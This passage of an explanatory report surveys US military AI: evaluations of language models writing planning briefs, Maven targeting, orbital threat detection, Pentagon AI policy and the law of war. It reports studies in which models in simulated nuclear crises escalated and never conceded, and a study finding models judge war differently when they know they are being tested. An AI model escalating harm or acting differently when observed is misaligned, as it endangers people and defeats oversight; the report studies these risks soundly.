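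Models did best at listing the limits on an operation (72 percent) and worst at identifying what the commander still needed to find out (31 percent). That is a serious weakness for a unit out of contact, which has to decide where to send its few scouts or drones.

At least 60 percent of the failures were plain omissions, while fewer than 2 percent involved incorrect or unsupported content. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments in a table, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". A separate set of requirements covered mistakes such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Each brief contained about four such mistakes, about two of them critical.

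Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues combined both kinds of failure in a weighted score:

score = (points for requirements met − penalties for mistakes) ÷ points available

A brief earns 2, 5 or 9 points for each requirement it meets, depending on the requirement's importance, and loses 5 or 9 for each mistake. A brief that earned 60 of 100 available points but made one mistake of each kind would score (60 − 14) ÷ 100 = 0.46. Muse Spark scored 0.574, and GLM-5.3, the best model that anyone can download, scored 0.505. The gap between the two models was fairly small in this test, which matters for a unit that runs its own model, because it would need a downloadable one or a special arrangement with the developer.

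Model size mattered more in some families than in others. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.12 higher than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek's larger model scored 0.05 higher than its smaller one, and two Gemini models tied. Even the smaller models usually run in data centers, so the results probably overstate how well a model that fits in a vehicle or a backpack would do. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered used ten to a hundred times as many tokens or more but made little consistent difference, which is more encouraging for small computers.

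A content filter also cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, with no message explaining why. A commander would want to know about such a filter before an operation, whatever limits AI companies set on military use.

The study has no human scores to compare these with, so nobody knows whether an experienced staff would have scored 62 percent or 95 percent. A model can write one of these briefs in minutes, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that a human team takes a week or more. The crises in the study were also much larger than anything a company commander faces. A question about water and routes involves fewer documents, but the commander has less time to check the answer.

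### Escalation in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examines what models do when they make the decisions themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

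Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation randomly escalated an already extreme choice. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

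The nuclear figures are a poor guide to the Marines' project. The models were playing heads of state in a contest that one side had to win, they had no human to answer to, and newer versions have replaced them. The deadline effect and the lack of concessions are more relevant, because the Marines want help in fast combat, where the right advice may be to withdraw. The Marine Corps could test for both by giving its agents situations in which experienced officers would pull back, with and without a deadline.

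The advice may also depend on how a user describes the situation, so two lieutenants who described the same ambush in different words might get different recommendations. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

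Test results may not carry over to real use either. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgments about war change when someone is testing their values. Researchers are still studying how to test military agents. For *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues interviewed experts on the problem.

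### Advice without time to check it

Supporters of these tools point mainly to speed and the shortage of staff. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites research in which language models showed potential for drafting military options quickly. At a Marine Corps school for officers, small groups of students must do planning work that larger staffs do in operational units, and the faculty considered this problem when deciding how to bring AI into the course, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*. Lieutenant General Joseph Matos, who commands the Marines' cyber forces, called AI "a game changer" in DVIDS's *Marine Corps Base Quantico hosts Generative AI Workshop*.

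Critics worry that models have flaws users can't see. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that without a rigorous understanding of models' biases, nobody can determine which military uses, if any, are suitable. It adds that commercial tests help little because military decisions rarely have a single correct answer. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) says models have potential in military simulations, especially under human control, but warns against overconfidence and cites earlier research in which models escalated conflicts disproportionately.

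It is uncertain how far officers would accept a model's plan. The West Point cadets who sometimes followed wrong advice about aircraft were judging a single label, which they could compare with the picture in front of them. An officer reading a plan with something missing has no wrong statement to reject, and has to think through the problem independently to find the gap. That takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The Marine Corps' rule to verify every output is therefore hardest to follow in the situations for which it is testing the agents, when units are cut off and the fighting is fast.

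A lieutenant who takes a minute or two to write down a few points before reading an agent's answer could benefit more from it. Suppose the lieutenant would think of 60 percent of the important points, the agent would also find 60 percent, and their omissions are unrelated. Together they would cover 84 percent of the points (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), or less if they tend to miss the same ones. But a lieutenant who reads the agent's list first may simply accept it and stay at 60 percent.

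## What do the intelligence, space and remaining projects do?

RIA Novosti reports that American "intelligence structures" already use AI to search satellite images and video for military objects, and that the Space Force is introducing it to look for threats in orbit. An analyst studying satellite images usually has more time to check the software than an officer in combat, and can often wait for a second image. RIA leaves out the projects of the Air Force, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and one of the two intelligence agencies, which are described in appendix I of GAO's report.

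### Is Maven one of the ten projects?

GAO describes Maven, the best-known American image-search system, only as an example of a use case. It doesn't mention Maven in the next paragraph, where it turns to the ten cases, although RIA's sentence about the image search fits that system.

RIA may have mistaken this general example for one of the ten cases. If so, it described six of the ten, not seven. The mistake would be easy to make, since both texts mention still images and video. But GAO presents Maven as a Pentagon project that helps military commands, so RIA's phrase "intelligence structures" more likely came from a case summary that named an intelligence agency.

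If the case belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the likelier of the two intelligence agencies, it may well involve Maven. When GAO sent out its questionnaire in the summer of 2025, NGA was producing Maven's computer-vision models, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. An agency that had to pick one AI use case could easily have picked its most famous one. So Maven, which is certainly GAO's example, is quite possibly also one of the ten projects.

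### How the software searches an image

The name "Maven" refers both to Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to analyze drone imagery, and to the Maven Smart System, a much larger platform that grew out of it and was built by the data-analysis company Palantir. The system processes data from satellites, radars, drones and intelligence reports, and identifies possible targets such as military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to GovCon Wire, which cites Reuters.

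Analysts want help because searching satellite images by eye is slow, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a satellite photographs an area 20 kilometers square, and each pixel covers a square of ground half a meter wide. The image has 1.6 billion pixels, and a tank 7 meters long is about 14 pixels long. An analyst who divided the image into 1,600 smaller squares and looked at each for ten seconds would need almost four and a half hours. If software flagged 80 of the squares and the analyst looked only at those, the search would take about 13 minutes.

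Most of the 80 alerts may be false, because targets are rare. A false alarm here wastes only ten seconds if the analyst recognizes it. Missed targets are a bigger worry, because nobody looks at the other 1,520 squares. An agency can estimate how many targets the software misses by having people search a random sample of the unflagged squares, but this takes up some of the time the software saved.

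Software can also compare a new image with an older one of the same place. Trucks at a depot that was empty yesterday may interest an analyst more than the same trucks at a busy base. The comparison works best when the images are taken from similar angles and in similar light. Otherwise, the software may report shadows, snow or a plowed field as changes.

A satellite image is also out of date by the time anyone acts on it. Half an hour after the satellite passes, a truck driving at 60 km/h may be 30 kilometers away. A warehouse will still be there, though its contents may have changed. Drone video helps with moving targets, but a drone usually covers a much smaller area than a satellite.

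The Maven Smart System combines these detections with other military data. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains among the system's inputs. Its other functions include planning, managing target lists and generative AI, according to CSIS. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff can now identify a target, work out a course of action and carry it out "all from one system". Maven therefore does much more than the image search that RIA describes.

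### Who runs Maven and who uses it

Responsibility for Maven has moved several times. The Pentagon's intelligence office ran it at first. CSIS writes that in 2022 the Biden administration split the work between NGA, which handled imagery and the recognition models, and the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, which paid for the licenses and managed the text functions.

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to end this split. According to Tom's Hardware, the memo gave the CDAO 30 days to take oversight from NGA, and it put the Army in charge of the contracts. Feinberg also wanted Maven to become a program of record by September 30. A program of record has its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget, so its funding is steadier than an experiment's.

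The full handover involved almost two dozen tasks due by the end of September, DefenseScoop reports. NGA had to give up the system's administration and support, and its role as authorizing official, the authority that decides whether software is secure enough to run on military networks. The passage DefenseScoop quotes doesn't mention the computer-vision models, so it is less clear who makes those now. The CDAO changed its name to Super Intelligence Office in November.

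If NGA's case was Maven, the agency that answered GAO's survey questions about safeguards in 2025 no longer runs the platform.

Maven's user base has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a new contract in May 2024 would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular kind of mission. Every combatant command was using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

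Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave these figures at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Many of these users probably never search images for targets, since Maven also serves planners and supply staff.

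Maven's expansion has continued since then. Vincent reports that from October 1, Marine Corps commands had to offer Maven accounts to authorized personnel at every level. An unnamed source told Vincent that this gave the service access to Maven's unclassified, secret and top secret versions. In late November the Coast Guard, which is normally part of the Department of Homeland Security, not the Pentagon, included Maven in its modernization plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

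In 2025 the Pentagon also raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, Vincent writes. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so actual spending can be lower. For fiscal year 2027 alone, the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, DefenseScoop reports.

### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

Officials mostly praise Maven for its speed. Stanley said at the September conference that it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Epic Fury. *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, quotes Stanley comparing Epic Fury with Army training. He said the Army teaches that a fire support cell, a staff group that coordinates artillery and other strikes, can handle 13 or 14 targets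 a day, while in Epic Fury "we were executing more than 1,000 a day".

The two figures for Epic Fury don't quite fit together:

13,000 targets ÷ 38 days ≈ 342 targets per day

The rate of 1,000 a day can apply only to the busiest days. Even the average is about 25 times what one cell handles, but a cell is a single staff group, while the average covers all the forces in a large air campaign. Those forces had many staffs working at once and had probably prepared some of the targets before the war began. A fairer test would compare similar staffs working on the same targets with and without Maven.

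The numbers also look less extraordinary when compared with older wars. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition carried out roughly 40,000 air strikes in 43 days without anything like Maven, although several strikes were often aimed at one target. Software may have let a much smaller staff do comparable work in 2026, as the research on the 18th Airborne Corps suggests, but the number of targets alone cannot establish that it did.

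Neither figure measures accuracy. Judging accuracy would require knowing how many of the 13,000 targets Maven identified, how many of those identifications were right, and how often people rejected the software's suggestions. If staff had misidentified even 1 percent of the targets, that would have meant 130 wrong strikes. Officials have published the rate of strikes but not of errors, so the public record supports the claim that the targeting was fast but not that it was accurate.

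Speed also affects how carefully people can check each target. If 20 teams shared the work equally around the clock, each team would have about 84 minutes per target on an average day and about 29 minutes on a day with 1,000 targets. Half an hour is enough to look at several images of a known military base, but it may be too short to find out whether a warehouse is still in military use, especially if the team also has to choose a weapon and estimate the danger to people nearby.

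Some people familiar with Maven questioned its early impact when the Pentagon appointed a new director for the program in the summer of 2026, Vincent reports in *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*. Harper reports that Stanley, the AI chief, said at the September conference that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses but still had trouble connecting its supply data for a war lasting months.

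### Finding a weapon among debris

The Space Force's project also searches for a few important objects among many harmless ones. RIA writes of disguised weapons, while Sputnik mentions only objects that may be disguised as debris. Sputnik is less cautious about the project's stage, saying the Space Force is already using the algorithms. Neither outlet reports that GAO confirmed such a weapon exists.

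Neither describes the sensors or the software, but the general problem is well understood. Radars on the ground track most objects in low orbits. They are less useful at great distances because an echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. An echo from 36,000 kilometers is about 1.7 million times weaker than one from 1,000 kilometers. Sunlight reflected from a satellite weakens only with the square of the distance, so it becomes about 1,300 times weaker over the same range. Telescopes therefore do much of the tracking of objects in high orbits.

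Radars and telescopes usually observe an object only now and then. Software fits an orbit to the measurements and predicts where the object will be next, so finding it somewhere else means that something has changed.

Even a tiny maneuver becomes visible this way. An object 500 kilometers up travels at about 7.6 kilometers per second and circles the Earth in about 95 minutes. If it fires an engine just long enough to gain half a meter per second, less than walking pace, its average altitude rises by about 1 kilometer. Each lap then takes slightly longer, and the object falls behind its predicted position by

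3π × 1 km ≈ 9.4 km per lap

After a day, or about 15 orbits, the object is some 140 kilometers behind. Noticing this is fairly easy, but it is harder for the software to work out why the object moved.

| What changes | What it may reveal | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The orbit drops faster than predicted | An engine firing | A solar storm has thickened the upper atmosphere, which slows the object |
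| The orbit rises | An engine firing | Leftover fuel is leaking from an old rocket stage |
| The object stops flickering | A working control system that has stopped it from tumbling | Its spin has slowed naturally |
| It stays close to a satellite for days | Spying or preparation for an attack | It is a fragment of that satellite, or a repair craft |

Brightness is useful because most objects are too small and distant for ground telescopes to show their shape. A tumbling rocket stage brightens and fades regularly as its sides reflect sunlight, while a controlled satellite's brightness usually changes more smoothly.

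A rising orbit is a better clue to a maneuver than a falling one, because air resistance lowers everything in low orbit but cannot raise anything. It is also hard to explain as chance when an object stays close to a satellite. Two objects may pass near each other by accident at several kilometers per second, but they need almost identical orbits to stay together.

Something like this happened in 2014, when an object from a Russian launch that American trackers had first listed as debris began to maneuver. Its movements revealed that it was a satellite, now known as Kosmos 2499. But a weapon that drifted and tumbled like a dead rocket stage for years would produce none of the clues in the table until it maneuvered, and better software could not find evidence that the sensors had not recorded. Trackers might do better to count and examine the objects that each launch releases.

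False alarms are likely to be a serious problem. If the software checked 40,000 objects a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 40 false alarms a day, or 1,200 a month. If one disguised weapon moved that month, at most one alert in about 1,200 would be correct.

The software could require two clues, such as a rising orbit and a change in brightness. If each appeared falsely in one object in a thousand, independently of the other, both would appear in one in a million, or about 15 false alarms a year. But if the software detected each real clue 90 percent of the time, it would detect both only 81 percent of the time. The number of false alarms would also be higher than 15 because the clues aren't fully independent. A collision with a small fragment can change both an object's orbit and its spin, which affects its brightness.

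Developers also have few, if any, confirmed examples of disguised weapons to train software on. A common solution is to train it on the normal behavior of debris so that it flags anything unusual. Such software can find kinds of threat that nobody anticipated, but unusual objects aren't necessarily hostile, so a person has to judge whether they are. Analysts can point another telescope at the object or check whether its owner announced a maneuver.

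### Analysts' screens compared with vehicles and drones

Maven and the Space Force's software mainly inform people who work away from the target, while the Army's XM30 sensors and the Navy's recognition software run on or near the machine that may have to react. The table gives rough estimates of the practical effects of this difference, though actual procedures may vary.

| Use | Who acts on the output | Time to react | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
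|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching satellite images | An analyst, then a targeting staff | Minutes to days | A few seconds of an analyst's time, or a wrong strike if nobody catches it | An enemy unit goes unseen |
| Watching orbit | Analysts and satellite operators | Often hours or days | Wasted fuel if a satellite moves away, or a diplomatic dispute | The loss of a satellite |
| Drone sensors on the XM30 | The crew, or a weapon that it controls | Seconds | A wasted shot or a destroyed friendly drone | A damaged vehicle and dead soldiers |
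| Target recognition on an uncrewed boat | A distant operator, or the boat itself if the link fails | Seconds to minutes | A wasted trip or an attack on civilians | A hostile vessel gets past |

Analysts can tolerate more false alarms than a vehicle crew because they have time to check alerts against another sensor. They should therefore be able to set a lower alert threshold and miss fewer targets. This advantage shrinks as the pace of strikes rises, because an analyst with hundreds of alerts waiting may give each one no more attention than a vehicle commander would.

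Errors can also spread further in a shared system than in a single vehicle. If the XM30's software mislabels a crow as a drone, the error affects one crew. A wrong label in a shared system can reach staffs at several headquarters, and each may treat the others' reports as confirmation, much as two drones can count a repeated sighting twice. Central software is easier to correct, though, because engineers can update it once for all connected users, while a boat with a weak radio link may keep an old model until it returns to port.

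The two kinds of system also need different computers. Analysts can use large models in data centers, but classified data limits which ones the Pentagon can use. According to Harper, Mazol said the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data center, and described secure computing power as one of its biggest challenges. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program that would pay for government-owned data centers and for computers in containers that troops could use near the fighting.

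Those containers would bring analysts' software closer to combat units. The Marine Corps discussed using Maven in such settings at a meeting in August 2026, and Vincent reports that the October order covers personnel "at any echelon" within the listed commands. A small unit could then receive the same alert as an analyst at headquarters but have only minutes to check it and perhaps no link for requesting another image.

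## What rules govern AI that finds targets?

The Pentagon has general policies for all its AI and a separate directive for weapons that can choose their own targets, so an alert on an analyst's screen falls under different American rules than the same alert on an armed boat. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, and it changed some of them in 2026. The law of war applies to every attack, whatever technology the attacker uses, and the Pentagon can't exempt itself from it.

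### From five principles to 64 lines of effort

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, repeats them in full. In short:

- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
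- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and switch off a system that shows it.

The reliability principle probably matters most for target recognition, because software that works in one place often fails in another. If a team has tested a detector only over open desert, using it over a town falls outside its tested uses, even if the enemy has the same tanks there. But the principle sets no minimum level of performance. A project office could arguably satisfy it with a detector that finds 60 percent of targets, as long as the office had defined the use, run the tests and accepted the result.

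In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the principles and added six "foundational tenets", which concern the organization more than the software. They cover governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, safeguards throughout development and purchase, formal requirements for each system, cooperation with industry, universities and allies, and a trained workforce.

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to a Pentagon office or organization. According to GAO, the CDAO supplies guidance and policy, while the components do most of the work and find the staff and money for it. One of the first tasks they completed was naming a person in charge of responsible AI.

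Suppose the Navy wants recognition software for a small boat. The reliability principle calls for a defined use and tests. Under the tenet on requirements, the project office turns this principle into a requirement an evaluator can check, such as finding 90 percent of small boats at 2 kilometers in rain. Without that requirement, the evaluator has nothing to test against. Other lines of effort should give the evaluator the tools and training to run the test.

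### What changed in January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026, in a memo to senior leaders, the combatant commands and the defense agencies (Department of War, 2026). The memo describes an "AI first" force as one in which every component, from combat units to offices, builds AI into its work. It was one of three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

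The strategy set new deadlines for AI projects and required the department to measure how much new AI helps its missions. It also set a goal of putting the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. That is fast for a large bureaucracy and leaves little time to find out where a model fails. The Marine Corps, for example, would have a month to test how well a new model does military planning before the next version was on its way.

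A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The ethical principles, the tenets and Directive 3000.09 are the Pentagon's own policies, so the board's power, read literally, could extend to parts of them. There is no public evidence that the board has used it that way, and officials mostly complain about more mundane obstacles, such as slow software certification and offices that won't share data.

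The strategy left the five principles in place, and GAO still describes responsible AI as the way the Pentagon puts them into practice. But according to GAO's summary, responsible AI now also means using models free of "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a requirement that earlier documents lacked. It applies to suppliers, whereas the earlier policies mostly covered the conduct of the Pentagon's own staff.

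### The dispute over company limits

A usage policy is the part of an AI company's terms that lists what customers may not do with its models. It can forbid uses that the law allows. Hegseth's memo ordered contract language permitting "any lawful use", which would leave the limits to the law and the Pentagon.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was willing to supply the Pentagon but insisted that the models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

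OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time of the break with Anthropic, and said its contract respected similar limits. The wording it published allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out letting its models independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon writes department policy, it could loosen part of that limit on its own. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) noted in January that the Pentagon also planned to put Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on both classified and unclassified networks.

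The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a commander shouldn't learn mid-operation that a supplier forbids the next step. A supplier can answer that it knows its model's weaknesses best, and that an attack can be legally permitted even when the model behind it is too unreliable for the job. But a contract limit is a crude remedy for unreliability because it stays the same when the model improves.

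The dispute matters more for some of the ten projects than for others. The agents for the Marines and Cyber Command apparently depend on large language models, which the Pentagon mostly gets from a few companies. The Army Research Laboratory is helping build the drone detector that is probably meant for the XM30, so no AI company's usage policy needs to apply to the detector.

### Who selects the target

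Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last published a full revision in January 2023. Its categories depend on who selects the target.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, but its software can find and track possible targets, point them out, rank them, time the shot and guide a missile to impact. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop.

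Just Security, a law and policy site, observed in July 2026 that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that writers routinely confuse the narrower categories. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that diplomats have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon either. A headline about "autonomous drones" may therefore refer to drones that steer themselves while a person makes every decision about force.

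The directive's central rule is that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a "human in the loop", because nobody has to approve each shot. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where to switch a weapon on, for how long and against what. The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon require more judgment in a city than on the open sea, but it makes it hard for an outsider to prove that a weapon breaks the rule.

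The directive also requires tests to give sufficient confidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for new input. Operators need clear controls for turning its functions on and off, and clear information about its status. The hardest requirement for recognition software is working against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, because camouflage the developers never saw can defeat a detector that passed every earlier test.

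Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the revision came out that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that it showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process for these weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to their ethical, legal and security risks.

### Two approvals and four exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

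An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures become substantially different from those officials approved. Retraining the weapon to attack a new class of ship would presumably require a review. A monthly update that only improves its recognition of the old class might not, though such an update can also make the software worse at recognizing rare types. If SOCOM sends new models to drones by radio, as it wants to, officials would often have to decide whether an update requires a new review, at least for any drones that carry autonomous weapons.

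Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against urgent or massed attacks, and that target objects rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

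An exempt weapon still has to meet the directive's rules on testing and human judgment. The Pentagon's acquisition guidance must also require a written record of why the weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover unarmed craft, mines, or cyber operations, so it does not apply to Cyber Command's agents even if they act on their own.

Parts of the 2023 directive may be out of date. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum came as Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline. A December 2023 law requires the Pentagon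 to tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days, but doesn't require it to tell the public.

### A warning sensor, a sea drone and a weapon that attacks by itself

The table applies the 2023 rules to the Army's vehicle sensor and the Navy's sea drone, with some variations. Pentagon lawyers might classify a real system differently once they knew its details.

| What the system does | Likely category | Senior review |
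|---|---|---|
| A vehicle's sensor warns the crew about a drone | Not a weapon system by itself | No |
| The sensor aims the gun, and a crew member selects the target and fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The gun fires at attacking drones by itself while the crew supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it only defends against urgent or massed attacks |
| An unarmed sea drone reports a possible target | Outside the directive | No |
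| An armed sea drone proposes a target, and an operator selects it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An armed sea drone can select and attack ships by itself if its link fails | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

The Army would not need the senior review to go from a sensor that only warns to a gun that fires by itself on the XM30. The exemption makes sense because a crew may have only seconds to react and the targets are machines, but it is broad. The testing rules are supposed to keep the gun from hitting friendly drones or bystanders, so their safety depends heavily on how realistic the tests are.

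Whether the sea drone needs the review depends on its software. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode in which they are meant to select targets by themselves, so a boat that always waits for an operator is exempt. If the Navy added a mode for attacking when the link is jammed, it would need both approvals, even if it planned to use that mode rarely. The directive would still not require the review for the boat to defend itself against an attacking craft under an operator's supervision.

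An operator's selection can also become a formality. If an operator has ten seconds to approve each of 30 proposed targets, the weapon is still formally semi-autonomous, though the software has done nearly all the choosing. The directive again calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum time.

The directive also applies to weapons one at a time, while an attack may depend on software spread across several machines. One program finds a truck, another ranks it and a third matches it to an aircraft. Soldiers call this sequence, from search to strike, the kill chain. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. This could bring systems like Maven under weapons rules. It would close a gap, but it could also put ordinary planning software through a review that the Pentagon designed for missiles and drones.

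### What a target label leaves undecided

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits how all sides may fight. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified. The United States still accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding.

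The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes these rules, applies them to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The paper leaves out software that only advises people, but the same duties apply to a person who attacks on such software's advice. That person still has much to decide after the software labels an object. Suppose, for example, that a drone's software reports "truck, 0.9".

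Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank nearly always meets this test because of what it is, while a civilian truck meets it only because of how it is used, such as when it carries soldiers to the front. When the soldiers get out and a family gets in, the truck is a civilian object again, even though the AI's label and score for it remain the same.

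It is even harder for AI to judge whether a person is a lawful target. A soldier who is surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to fight is protected, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands, which may look to a sensor like lifting a weapon to fire. States also disagree on what a white flag means. France and Belgium are among those that treat it as surrender, while the US and Canada treat it as a wish to talk.

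Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attacking a truck that carries ammunition is probably lawful on an empty road but probably not beside a crowded market. Attackers also have to count foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power because a strike cut a cable. There is no formula for "excessive", and a recognition score measures neither civilian harm nor military advantage.

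Precaution means attackers must do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians. They might take another look at the truck, choose a smaller bomb, warn people nearby or wait until the truck has left the market. They must also call off an attack if they learn that it would be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a staff with half an hour and a second satellite image has to do more than a crew with six seconds. A weapon's speed does not by itself excuse an attacker from taking precautions. The ICRC holds that the law may require an attacker to use a slower weapon if doing so is feasible and reduces the danger to civilians by letting a person intervene.

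With an autonomous weapon, a person has to make all these judgments before switching it on. The ICRC argues that the commander must be confident that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. Suppose 30 trucks an hour use a road, and a weapon may attack any truck that fits its profile. About 60 trucks could trigger an attack during a two-hour search, compared with about five during a ten-minute search. This is why the ICRC wants limits on how long such weapons operate and how much ground they cover.

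Some weapons are illegal in any setting because nobody can aim them at a specific military objective or limit their effects. The ICRC thinks this rule covers autonomous weapons whose behavior users cannot understand or predict, including those that keep learning after launch. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose drones may together behave in ways no one planned. CHAOS might raise this issue if SOCOM used it to coordinate armed drones that choose their own targets, but no public information suggests that SOCOM plans to do so.

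States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review whether each new weapon is lawful. The Pentagon carries out such reviews under its own rules. According to the ICRC, a state has to repeat the review when new software changes how a weapon selects or attacks its targets. A reviewer can reject a weapon that is bound to break the law, but cannot know in advance whether a particular target will be near civilians when it is attacked.

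### The November decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Supporters of a treaty on AI weapons went into the review conference of November 2026 with a large majority. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a related resolution at the United Nations on October 29, and describes two plans for the negotiations. A group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee in charge, proposed a slower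 schedule, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

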